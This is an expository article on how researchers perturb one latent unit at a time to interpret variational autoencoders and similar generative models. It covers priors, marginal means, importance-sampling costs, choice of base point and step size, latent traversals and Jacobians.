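# Perturbing one latent unit at a time to see what it controls in a deep generative model

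## Latent units, priors and decoders

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces artificial data resembling its training examples, such as photographs, brain scans or profiles of gene activity. It computes each output from a short vector of hidden numbers, called latent units. Perturbing a latent unit means changing its value while keeping the others fixed. Comparing the outputs before and after the change gives an idea of what the unit controls.

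Much of the work on perturbation concerns the variational autoencoder (VAE). Scientists have applied VAEs to animal movement, vocal communication, gene expression in single cells and the electrical activity of neurons, typically with 32 to 128 latent units (*Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models*, 2026). With two units, a researcher can decode a grid of points and see the whole latent space on one page. This stops working at higher dimensions. A flat projection can mix separate regions together and hide the boundaries between them (Kalinin, *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, 2026). An obvious alternative is to go through the units one by one.

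### A recipe with two draws

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes a directed generative model that produces data in two steps. The model first draws a latent vector h from a fixed probability distribution p(h), called the prior. It then draws an output x from p(x|h), the distribution of outputs given that latent vector. The model is called "directed" because the dependence runs from h to x.

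The decoder is the neural network that connects the two steps. It takes h and returns the parameters of p(x|h). For black-and-white images, these are one probability per pixel, and the second draw turns each pixel on with that probability. For a brain scan, they might be a mean and a variance for every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. People who inspect a decoder usually look at the means or probabilities and skip the second draw, which would only add noise.

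Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, stack several layers of latent units. They draw the top layer first, and each lower layer is a nonlinear function of the one above it plus fresh noise. In a generative adversarial network, another widely used type of model, h determines the output exactly, without a second random draw for the output.

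Even if the prior is Gaussian and p(x|h) is Gaussian for every h, the outputs follow a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, one for each latent vector. The decoder sets the centre of each one. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give this flexibility as the main attraction of such models. Because the prior and p(x|h) are so simple, all the interesting structure is in the decoder, where nobody can read it directly.

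### Why the recipe is hard to run backwards

Generating data is easy. The reverse problem is to take a data point x and find which latent vectors could have produced it. The answer is the posterior distribution p(h|x), and Bayes' rule supplies a formula:

p(h|x) = p(x|h) p(h) / p(x)

Computing the numerator, p(x|h) p(h), takes one run of the decoder. The denominator is the total probability that the model assigns to x, which is the integral of p(x|h) p(h) over every possible latent vector. This integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Approximating it on a grid is infeasible, because ten values for each of 64 units give 10⁶⁴ points, and each point needs its own run of the decoder. Random draws from the prior also work poorly, because almost every latent vector decodes to something unlike x and adds almost nothing to the sum.

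This blocks training as well as inference, because the natural way to fit the model is to adjust the decoder to make the data as probable as possible, which requires computing p(x).

### Training an encoder and a decoder together

The variational autoencoder gets around this obstacle by adding a second network, the encoder. Kingma and Welling introduced it in 2013, and Rezende and colleagues independently arrived at essentially the same method. The encoder takes a data point x and returns an approximate posterior q(h|x), a distribution over latent vectors likely to have produced x. It usually outputs a mean and a variance for each latent unit. The encoder needs only one pass per data point, whereas older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each one.

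Both networks train on a single objective, the variational lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|h)] − KL(q(h|x) ‖ p(h))

Here E is the average over latent vectors drawn from q(h|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training increases the right-hand side.

The first term measures reconstruction quality. It is high when the latent vectors that the encoder assigns to x decode to something close to x. If p(x|h) is Gaussian with a fixed variance, raising this term is the same as lowering the squared error between x and the decoder's mean output.

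The second term rewards staying near the prior, which penalizes the information each unit carries about the data. If the prior for each unit is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for that unit is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A unit that the encoder leaves at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every data point has no penalty but carries no information, which is how inactive units arise. A unit that the encoder places precisely, say at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8. That precision is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by at least as much.

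The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true posterior, which is intractable. As Kingma and Welling explain in their 2019 introduction, raising the bound therefore makes the data more probable under the decoder, at least approximately, and brings the encoder's approximation closer to the true posterior.

Training a neural network requires derivatives, which cannot be passed directly through a random draw from q(h|x). Instead, we can draw a noise value ε from a standard distribution and set h = μ + σε. Because ε does not depend on μ or σ, derivatives can pass through both. In their 2013 experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one draw of ε per data point was enough, provided each training step averaged over a batch of about 100 data points.

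### The centre and scale of a unit

Almost all of these models use a factorised prior, which means that p(h) is a product of separate distributions, one for each unit:

p(h) = p(h₁) p(h₂) … p(hₙ)

Under such a prior, the value of one unit carries no information about the others. The decoder can still combine the units in any way, so the effect of one unit on the output may depend on the values of the rest.

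Each unit's distribution is symmetric about a centre, and its scale sets how widely it spreads. Every value of the unit can be written as centre + scale × ε, where ε follows the standard version of the distribution, with centre 0 and scale 1.

For a Gaussian prior, the centre is the mean and the scale is the standard deviation. Most VAEs fix these at 0 and 1 for every unit.

The logistic distribution is also a symmetric bell curve centred on its mean, but with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its standard deviation is πs/√3, or about 1.81 times its scale s, so a shift of one scale is a smaller change for a logistic unit than for a Gaussian one. Starting from the centre, the shift takes a Gaussian unit to the 84th percentile of its distribution but a logistic unit only to the 73rd.

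Hjelm, Plis and Calhoun (2016), in *Variational Autoencoders for Feature Detection of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, chose the logistic prior and fitted its parameters during training. Their starting point was independent component analysis, a standard technique in brain imaging that explains each scan as a weighted sum of independent sources. The technique needs non-Gaussian sources because a cloud of points from a standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so one cannot tell from the data which set of axes is the right one.

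The encoder also returns a centre and a scale for each unit. These are easy to confuse with the prior's centre and scale, but they change with every data point, whereas the prior has one pair per unit for the whole model.

### Disentangled representations

A representation is disentangled when each latent unit controls one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's position or a facial expression. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) describes the goal as units that are sensitive to a single factor and relatively indifferent to the others. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that the idea has never had an agreed formal definition.

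Definitions of disentanglement differ partly in whether they describe the encoder or the decoder. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) says that a change in one true factor of the data should change one coordinate of the representation. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) starts from the decoder instead, and says that varying one learned factor should change the output exactly as varying the matching true factors would. Perturbing a latent unit tests the decoder rather than the encoder.

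If every unit had one meaning, 64 short descriptions would cover a 64-unit model, and a user could change one property of an image without changing the others. Higgins and colleagues also hoped for better generalisation, since what a system learns about one factor would carry over to new combinations of the others. In brain imaging, Hjelm and colleagues wanted features as independent of one another as possible and regarded the factorised prior as a way to get them.

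Individual latent units sometimes do learn to control individual factors. Higgins and colleagues built a dataset of 737,280 small images of a heart, an oval and a square that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. They trained a VAE with ten latent units and multiplied the second term of the lower bound by a factor β, set to 4, to penalize information in the latent units more heavily. Five units represented the four factors. One followed horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two shared rotation, apparently as its sine and cosine. The other five went unused. With β at 0, the units did not separate the factors this way. A high β made reconstructions blurrier, and too high a value made the units mix factors again.

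Even in this successful case, the model did not quite learn one unit per factor, because it used two units for rotation. The researchers could match units to factors only because they had generated the images and knew the factors in advance.

When single units line up with features of the data, part of the reason is a simplification meant to save computation. Encoders usually return a separate scale for each unit and no correlations between units. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) works through the consequences, most clearly for a linear decoder. There the data determine the decoder only up to a rotation of the latent space, so a single unit could stand for any mixture of features. But an encoder without correlations can match the true posterior only if different units move the output in perpendicular directions. The units must then correspond to the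 principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, though their order and sign remain arbitrary. The simplification favours the same alignment in a nonlinear decoder, but it acts only on average and does not guarantee the result.

A factorised prior does not guarantee that individual latent units are meaningful. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any such prior with at least two units, the latent space can be remapped in infinitely many ways that make every new unit depend on every old one without changing the prior or the distribution of the data. Two models related in this way fit the data equally well, even if one is perfectly disentangled and the other completely entangled. Any meaning the units have must come from something else, such as the form of the encoder or regularities in the data.

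Even when the latent axes line up neatly, one unit can mix two things. Kalinin shows that a VAE can incur a smaller penalty by storing a class label along a coordinate it already uses for a continuous property than by using a new coordinate. The KL term in the lower bound helps only a little in interpreting a unit, because it measures how much information the unit carries but not what that information is about, as Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) observe in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*.

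Hjelm and colleagues trained a VAE with 64 logistic units on brain scans from 163 patients with schizophrenia and 156 healthy controls. Each scan consisted of 60,465 voxels of grey matter. The objective had a reconstruction term and a prior term, neither of which refers to a brain region or a diagnosis, so the trained units had no labels. Any one of them might alter a single region, several regions, or nothing, and the way to find out was to vary its value and see which voxels changed.

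## The exact effect of one unit and what it costs to compute

Anyone who varies one unit of a 64-unit model has to decide what to do with the other 63. The choice matters because raising one unit might add grey matter to a region of a brain scan at one setting of the others and do nothing at another. To avoid picking a single setting, a researcher can average over all of them, giving each the weight it has under the prior. The result is the marginal of the unit:

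p(x|hᵢ) = ∫ p(x|h) p(h₋ᵢ) dh₋ᵢ

Here hᵢ is the unit of interest, h₋ᵢ is all the other units, and p(h₋ᵢ) is their prior. The marginal is the distribution of the model's outputs when unit i has a given value and the other units are drawn from their prior. The unit's overall effect is how this distribution changes with hᵢ. If it doesn't change, knowing hᵢ alone doesn't help predict the output.

The marginal depends only on the model, not on an arbitrary starting point. Averaging the marginals over the prior of hᵢ gives back p(x), so together they cover everything the model can produce. Under a factorised prior, the units are independent, so setting a unit to a value gives the same marginal as observing it at that value. For example, if we generate a million images and keep those in which unit 7 is near 1.5, they will look like images generated with unit 7 fixed at 1.5.

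### Estimating the density of one image

In their brain-scan study, Hjelm and colleagues started from the marginal as the way to visualise a unit, but called it "computationally infeasible" for most models. The obstacle is the same as for p(x), with one unit fewer to integrate over. They describe an approximation based on importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. It takes one image x and one value of hᵢ:

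1. Encode x, and draw M settings of the other units from the approximate posterior q(h₋ᵢ|x).
2. For each setting, run the decoder with unit i at the chosen value to get p(x|h), and multiply it by the prior density p(h₋ᵢ).
3. Divide the product by q(h₋ᵢ|x), the density with which the encoder proposes that setting.
4. Average the M ratios, which are the importance weights.

As a formula, with m numbering the draws:

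p(x|hᵢ) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(x|hᵢ, h₋ᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) p(h₋ᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) / q(h₋ᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾|x)

The encoder samples some settings far more often than the prior does, so the division gives each of those draws less weight.

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor 1/M, where M is the number of draws, so with 100,000 draws it would give a density 100,000 times too high. This is almost certainly a slip, because *Iterative Refinement of the Approximate Posterior for Directed Belief Networks* (Hjelm, Cho and colleagues, 2015) includes the factor in the corresponding formula for p(x). The slip does not affect comparisons between two values of hᵢ, as long as both use the same number of draws.

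A bigger limitation is that the estimate gives only a single number, the density of one image at one value of one unit. Hjelm and colleagues raise this limitation because they wanted to know how the image changes as hᵢ changes. Repeating the estimate at 20 values of hᵢ would give a curve of that image's density, but it would not show what the unit changes in the image.

### Why the density needs so many draws

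Hjelm and colleagues say that around 100,000 draws are needed for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They do not derive the figure, but it matches the number researchers then used to estimate p(x) on the same dataset. For example, in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, Bornschein and Bengio (2014) typically used 100,000 draws to evaluate a trained model, although they needed only about five per image to train it.

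This many draws are needed because the weights are very uneven, and a few draws supply almost the whole sum. A common measure of this unevenness is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one draw out of 1,000 has weight 1 and the other 999 have weight 0.001, the effective sample size is about 4.

The weights are uneven when the draws do not match the settings that could have produced x. Bornschein and Bengio show that if the draws come from the exact posterior, every ratio equals p(x), so one draw is enough. A good match is harder to get for the marginal of a unit, because the right settings of the other units depend on hᵢ. For example, if x is an upright 7 and a high value of unit i slants the digit, the other units would have to undo the slant to reproduce x. An encoder given only the upright 7 will rarely propose such settings.

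Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that roughly e^L draws are necessary and sufficient, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplies the draws, provided the logarithm of the weights stays fairly close to its average. The more familiar method, calculating the variance of the estimate, can greatly overstate the number of draws needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the variance, which can be infinite even when L is finite.

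By this rule, 100,000 draws correspond to a divergence of about 11.5. Spread evenly over 63 independent units, that is only 0.18 per unit, so correcting an encoder that is slightly wrong about every unit can still take many draws. Drawing from the prior takes far more. If ten units each have a divergence of 3.8, as in the earlier example of a precisely placed unit, the total is 38, which requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ draws. Rezende and colleagues found that even with just two latent units, very few draws from the prior fell where the posterior had significant mass.

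The figure of 100,000 therefore depends on the model and the quality of the proposals. In *Variational Inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016), the draws came from a Gaussian centred on a refined estimate of the posterior mean, and the estimate of p(x) hardly changed beyond 2,000 draws. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* used 6,724 evenly spaced points to obtain tight estimates with two latent units. *In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough* (2010), however, reports that estimates for one older network were still slightly off after 100,000 draws.

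### The marginal mean

For most purposes, nobody needs the density of a particular image. To see what a unit does, it is usually enough to know how the average output changes with its value. This average is the marginal mean:

E[x|hᵢ = a] = E[f(a, h₋ᵢ)]

Here f is the decoder's mean output, and the average on the right is over the prior of the other units. We can estimate this average by fixing unit i at a, drawing the other units from the prior, running the decoder, and averaging the outputs pixel by pixel. This requires no encoder, weights or target image.

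Draws from the prior work well for estimating the marginal mean, although they work very poorly for the density. The density averages p(x|h), which is close to zero for almost every draw and very large for a few. The marginal mean averages the decoder's output, which is an ordinary image for every draw. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the output across draws, divided by the square root of the number of draws. A pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 1,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.016, whether the model has 10 latent units or 1,000. Ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many draws.

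The effect of a unit is a difference between two marginal means, for example with the unit at its centre and one scale above it. Pairing the draws, by using the same settings of the other units for both values, makes the estimate more precise because whatever those units contribute equally to both outputs cancels. Suppose a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, but the change caused by the unit has a standard deviation of only 0.05. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0016, compared with 0.0089 for separate draws. Matching that precision without pairing would take 32 times as many draws.

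In statistics, the difference between the marginal mean and the overall mean output is called the unit's main effect. It is one term in the ANOVA decomposition, which *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out in general form. In this decomposition, the output is the sum of a constant, a term for each unit, a term for each pair of units, and so on. The term for a group of units is the average output given their values, minus the constant and the terms for all smaller groups within it. When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output.

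*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) describes two measures for each input that together show how much the marginal mean leaves out. The first-order Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance due to the input's main effect alone, and the total index adds the share due to every interaction that involves the input. A large gap between them indicates strong interactions.

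Suppose a pixel's value is h₁ + h₁h₂, where both units have standard Gaussian priors. Unit 2 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. Its marginal mean is 0 at every value of h₂, but raising h₂ from 0 to 1 doubles the pixel's standard deviation. The full marginal includes this change, and a researcher can find it with little computation by looking at individual outputs instead of their average, because each draw from the marginal takes only one run of the decoder.

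Another way to stop opposite effects from cancelling is to square the changes before averaging. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) does this with a measure called causal effect strength. The paper sets one latent unit to a fixed value, computes the squared change in the decoder's output, and averages over the latent vectors of real data instead of draws from the prior. The measure gives the size of a unit's effect but does not show what the effect looks like.

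### Clamping a unit in a deep belief network

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues averaged over the other units before variational autoencoders existed, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They did this for deep belief networks, an older type of generative model with layers of binary units. The top two layers of such a network influence each other in both directions, so their units are not independent and there is no simple way to draw them all at once. The usual solution is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws each layer in turn given the other.

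Erhan and colleagues clamped one unit to 1, holding it there while Gibbs sampling updated the rest. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current state down through the lower layers to produce an image. The average of these images estimates E[x|hᵢ = 1], the expected output with the unit on. The idea came from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who had clamped a label instead of a hidden unit to generate digits of a chosen class. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* describes their network, in which 10 label units and 500 high-level units connect to a top layer of 2,000.

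On handwritten digits, the samples for each unit fell into one or two clusters, and their average looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. On 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, the samples for a given unit all showed roughly the same pattern. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the samples formed many clusters and their average was no longer interpretable. The marginal mean of a variational autoencoder could fail in the same way on varied data, however accurately it is computed.

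Erhan and colleagues also compared the averages with activation maximisation, which searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly and tended to produce parts of digits, while clamping produced whole ones. They suggest that the parts may represent the unit more accurately, because a whole digit also reflects the other units. Subtracting the average with the unit off would have removed much of this shared content, but they plotted only the average with the unit on. Erhan's *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* also describes tools for visualising a unit's "invariance manifold", the range of inputs to which it responds in much the same way.

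Clamping can also be slow because successive Gibbs samples resemble one another, and Erhan and colleagues warn that the chain does not always move well between different kinds of image. A factorised prior removes this problem, because each draw of the other units is independent of the previous one.

### The cost for 64 units

Hjelm and colleagues used the one-unit probe, which holds the other units at their centres instead of averaging over them. A 64-unit model needs one decoder pass at the base point and one for each shifted unit. The table compares the probe with the two averages when each unit takes two values, the centre and one scale above it.

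| Quantity | Calculation | Decoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-unit probe | 1 + 64 | 65 |
| Difference in marginal means, 1,000 paired draws per unit | 64 × 2 × 1,000 | 128,000 |
| Density of one image, 100,000 draws per value | 64 × 2 × 100,000 | 12.8 million |

The marginal means take about 2,000 times as many passes as the probe, but a small decoder can still run them quickly. The decoder in the brain-scan study has a single intermediate layer of 500 units, so computing the mean image of 60,465 voxels takes about 30 million multiplications. All 128,000 passes take about 4 × 10¹² multiplications. A graphics card that performs a trillion multiplications per second, which is slow by current standards, would finish in about four seconds.

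Hjelm and colleagues were right that the marginal density takes a lot of computation to estimate. But their brain maps show one value per voxel, and a difference in marginal means also has one value per voxel, so they could have computed the averaged effect of every unit without estimating a density.

The time the probe saves matters more when the decoder is slow. If each output takes one second, the probe finishes in about a minute, while computing the marginal means takes almost 36 hours. Using 50 pairs instead of 1,000 reduces the 36 hours to under two, but makes the standard error about 4.5 times as large.

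## The one-unit perturbation step by step

Hjelm and colleagues replaced the marginal with a comparison of two outputs. For the first, unit i is one scale above its centre and every other unit is at its own centre. For the second, all the units are at their centres. They wrote the comparison as:

Δp(x|hᵢ)/Δhᵢ ≈ p(x|hᵢ = μᵢ + sᵢ, h₋ᵢ = μ₋ᵢ) − p(x|h = μ)

Here μ and s are the centres and scales of the prior. The formula contains probability densities, but what a brain map shows is the difference between two mean outputs of the decoder:

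Δᵢ = f(μ + sᵢeᵢ) − f(μ)

where f is again the decoder's mean output and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This difference is the one-unit probe.

The left side of the printed formula is a ratio, the change in the output per unit of change in hᵢ. The right side isn't divided by the step sᵢ, so it gives the change in the output when hᵢ shifts by one scale. If a unit has a scale of 0.5 and shifting it by that amount raises a voxel by 0.02, the right side is 0.02 but the ratio is 0.04.

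Units are easier to compare without the division, because a unit's numerical range is arbitrary when training also fits the prior. Suppose we double every value of unit i, double its centre and scale in the prior, and halve the decoder's weights on it. The model still produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, and the probe stays the same, but the ratio halves.

Hjelm and colleagues warn that their approximation "does not capture the full generative effect of the latent variables", though they consider it good enough for a demonstration. Other researchers also change one unit at a time, but they use different starting points, steps and ways of comparing the outputs.

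### Choosing a base point

The centre of the prior is the simplest base point. It requires no data and gives a single result for each unit.

*Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (Cheung, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) used a similar base point for handwritten digits. Its autoencoder had two latent units and a separate input for the class of digit. It had no prior, but the latent values of the test images were roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35. With both latent units at 0, the decoder drew each digit in its standard form. Moving away from 0 made the digits more stylised but less probable. Because the class was a separate input, the researchers could use ten base points, one per digit. They found that a given latent value produced the same style in every class.

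A model without a class input has only one centre. If the model was trained on varied data, its output at that centre may be a blend that resembles no real example.

The base point can also be the average latent vector of the training data. This makes sense when the model has no prior, or when the encoded data are not centred where the prior is. A researcher can also average over one group. *Self-Supervised Distillation of Legacy Rule-Based Methods for Enhanced EEG-Based Decision-Making* (2025) applies a VAE to short events in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its base point is the mean latent vector of the events that a classifier labelled pathological, so the perturbations show how each unit alters a typical pathological event. However, an average latent vector may not correspond to any actual event.

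The third common choice is the latent vector of a real example. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) call the result a posterior traversal in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, to distinguish it from a traversal of the prior. This choice suits questions about a particular case, such as what would change in one patient's scan. The unperturbed output also looks like real data if the model reconstructs well.

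The disadvantage is that the result depends on the example. *3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder* (2023) encodes the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level on 15 April 2019, then maps how the temperature changes when one unit rises or falls by 1. The same shift gives different maps on different days, partly because the decoder is nonlinear and its response depends on the starting point. The maps also differ because the decoder's standardised output is converted to degrees using a standard deviation that changes with the season. Comparing the standardised outputs would remove this second effect and leave only the decoder's.

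Using several examples helps show which effects are general. In *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), each row of a traversal figure starts from a different image. *PCA-VAE* (2026) reports "coherent and consistent" changes along five latent directions, but demonstrates them on a single face, so readers can't tell whether they carry over to other faces.

*Pic2Spec* (Premachandran, Bhuyan and Tadesse, 2026) perturbs each unit starting from the latent vector of every test cell, then averages the responses. With 100 latent units and 270 bacterial test images, this takes 27,270 decoder passes, compared with 101 for a probe from the prior's centre. The result is close to averaging a unit's effect over the settings of all the other units, except that those settings come from encoded data instead of the prior.

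### Choosing a step

A step of one scale reaches a different percentile under different priors. It takes a Gaussian unit to the 84th percentile but a logistic unit only to the 73rd. The logistic unit would have to move 1.67 scales to reach the 84th. A map from a logistic model may therefore be fainter than one from a Gaussian model only because of the step.

In a model with several layers of latent units, each layer can have its own prior scale. *Boxhead* (2021) therefore moves each unit three standard deviations of its layer's prior in either direction.

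Some researchers instead base the size of the shift on the encoder's standard deviation for the example. In *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024), Bairouk, Maras and colleagues trained a VAE with 32 latent units on camera images from a car and shifted each unit by two encoder standard deviations in either direction. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) uses 2.5 standard deviations.

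This choice makes it hard to compare the strengths of units. Consider a linear decoder with one latent unit and a standard Gaussian prior. Let w be the size of the change in the whole output when the unit rises by 1, and let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The posterior standard deviation of the unit is:

σ = 1/√(1 + w²/τ²)

A shift of one posterior standard deviation changes the output by wσ, which is always less than τ. If τ is 1, a unit with w = 10 changes the output by 0.995 and a unit with w = 3 changes it by 0.949, even though the first unit is more than three times as strong. The changes are similar because the data determine a stronger unit's value more precisely, which makes the step smaller. A posterior step therefore measures how much the output varies among the latent values likely to have produced one image, not how much the unit contributes to differences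 between images.

The table compares several steps. All but the first row assume a standard Gaussian prior, and the last column assumes that the unit starts at its centre.

| Step | Distance in prior standard deviations | Percentile reached |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic scale | 0.55 | 73rd |
| One Gaussian standard deviation | 1 | 84th |
| Two encoder standard deviations, precisely encoded unit (σ = 0.1) | 0.2 | 58th |
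| Two encoder standard deviations, inactive unit (σ = 1) | 2 | 98th |
| End of a fixed range from −3 to 3 | 3 | 99.9th |

With the encoder's standard deviation, an inactive unit moves ten times as far as one that carries precise information.

Lang and colleagues list a compromise, which is to start at the encoded value but use the same half-width for every example and every unit.

The step size can also be based on the spread of a unit's encoded values over a dataset. Premachandran and colleagues use the standard deviation over their test cells. The EEG study moves each unit from the 0.001 quantile of its encoded values to the 0.999 quantile, a range that also works for skewed distributions.

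A unit's encoder means can vary much less over a dataset than the prior does. If the unit's encoded distribution over the whole dataset matches a standard Gaussian prior, the variance of the means is 1 minus the average encoder variance. The means then have a standard deviation of 0.995 if the encoder standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.44 if it is 0.9. An inactive unit's means hardly vary, so a step scaled to their spread barely moves the unit.

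Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, used VAEs trained on simple geometric shapes. Some latent units had standard deviations far below 1, so a traversal from −3 to 3 would have left the range of the data. They instead traversed from 1.5 times the smallest value to 1.5 times the largest value found in 128 images.

A fixed range is still useful when all the units have the same prior, because it makes their effects comparable. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) moves every unit of a face model from −2 to 2. It orders the units by importance, estimated from how precisely the encoder determines each one. The first ten produce large changes, and later ones produce gradually smaller changes.

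Very long steps push the decoder beyond the outputs it learned to produce. *dpVAEs* (2019) shows faces after shifts of five standard deviations in either direction, and a draw from a standard Gaussian lands farther than that from the mean only about once in 1.7 million times. The results can still look plausible, so a plausible image is not evidence that the unit takes such extreme values in real data. For example, Cheung and colleagues trained a model of faces whose input for each expression lay between 0 and 1, then varied that input from −5 to 5. High values exaggerated the expression, and negative values produced its opposite, with closed eyes where the other extreme had open ones, although no training label described such opposites.

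A researcher can also set a unit to a fixed value instead of shifting it, as *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* does. How far the unit moves then depends on its starting value in each example. Setting it to 0 moves it a long way if it was at 2 but hardly at all if it was at 0.1. The EEG study sets each unit to 0 to see whether pathological and non-pathological events become harder to tell apart. Setting a unit to 0 tests what its existing values contribute, whereas shifting it tests how the output responds to a change.

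### One difference or two

The probe is a one-sided difference, because it only raises the unit. A symmetric difference compares the output after raising the unit with the output after lowering it:

f(μ + sᵢeᵢ) − f(μ − sᵢeᵢ)

For 64 units, perturbing each unit in both directions takes 128 decoder passes, compared with 65 for one direction plus a baseline. The extra passes separate the direction of the effect from its curvature. Suppose a pixel's value is ah + bh², where h is the unit's value, and the unit moves from 0 by 1 in each direction. The one-sided difference is a + b, which combines slope and curvature. Half the symmetric difference is a, the slope at 0.

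But a symmetric difference misses any change that is the same in both directions. If a is 0 and b is 1, raising or lowering the unit brightens the pixel by 1, and the symmetric difference is 0. A researcher who looked only at that difference would conclude that the unit has no effect on the pixel. Keeping the two one-sided differences separate avoids this problem, and the only extra computation is the base output. The weather study shows both maps.

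Bairouk and colleagues use a symmetric difference for images but combine all three comparisons when they measure steering. Their VAE feeds a small network of 19 artificial neurons that outputs a steering command. If y⁺, y⁻ and y⁰ are the commands after raising the unit, after lowering it and with no change, the "impact score" of the unit is:

(|y⁺ − y⁰| + |y⁻ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁻|)/3

If both shifts turn the wheel left by 0.6, the symmetric difference is 0 but the score is 0.4. If they turn it by 0.6 in opposite directions, the score is 0.8.

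### Latent traversals

A latent traversal extends the comparison from two values of a unit to a series. For 64 units, with seven values each including a shared base point, this takes 385 decoder passes. Unlike a comparison of two outputs, a traversal can show whether a face turns steadily from left to right or stays the same until the unit passes a threshold.

Cheung and colleagues published traversals in 2014, and the β-VAE papers later made them a standard figure. The β-VAE is a VAE variant that multiplies the prior term of the lower bound by β. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues showed a column of images for each of their ten latent units. They encoded an image from the dataset, moved one unit over three standard deviations around the prior mean, and kept the other nine at their encoded values.

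Higgins, Matthey and colleagues named the method in *β-VAE* (2017), and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* followed in 2018. *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* uses the same procedure, with a range from −3 to 3. Kleinman and colleagues reuse the 2018 paper's encoder and decoder designs and present their own traversals. In 2026, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* called latent traversal "a standard procedure" for evaluating latent spaces, but it uses the term more loosely, for a random walk that can change many units at once.

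Published traversals often show only some of the units. In the figures after their first, Higgins and colleagues show the units that carry the most information. *dpVAEs* shows the five units with the largest spread over the data, and *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* shows six that vary strongly and correlate with known factors. Such figures indicate what the best units do, but not how many other units are as clear.

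### Finite steps and derivatives

The decoder's derivative describes the effect of an extremely small step. The derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the units form a table called the Jacobian, with one column per unit. Multiplying a column by the unit's scale gives an estimate of the probe:

Δᵢ ≈ sᵢ ∂f/∂hᵢ

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line between the two points. Otherwise, the finite step includes changes that the derivative misses.

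Suppose a unit moves a white square sideways across a black background. The derivative of the image with respect to that unit is nonzero only at the square's left and right edges, because a tiny movement changes nothing else. If a step moves the square by more than its width, the difference map shows two whole squares, a bright one at the new position and a dark one at the old. Neither map looks much like a moving square, which is one reason to show the outputs themselves.

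A derivative can also be zero even when a finite step has an effect. Many decoders contain rectified linear units, which output 0 until their input becomes positive. If a pixel's value is max(0, h − 0.5), its derivative at h = 0 is 0, but raising h to 1 raises the pixel to 0.5. A derivative can overstate the effect when the step brings a pixel near its limit. If the pixel's value is 1/(1 + e^(−6h)), the derivative at h = 0 is 1.5, which suggests that raising h to 1 would raise the pixel from 0.5 to 2, but it rises only to 0.998.

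Cheung and colleagues compared the two approaches on their digit model. They set the latent units to 0, computed the Jacobian for each digit class and plotted its columns as images. These images "locally mirror" the traversals. Raising the second latent unit towards two standard deviations slants the digit, and the matching column of the Jacobian has bright and dark bands along the vertical strokes, as expected if those strokes are starting to tilt. The agreement suggests that the decoder responds smoothly around 0 for these two units. This is a favourable case because the images are simple, the class is a separate input and there are only two latent units.

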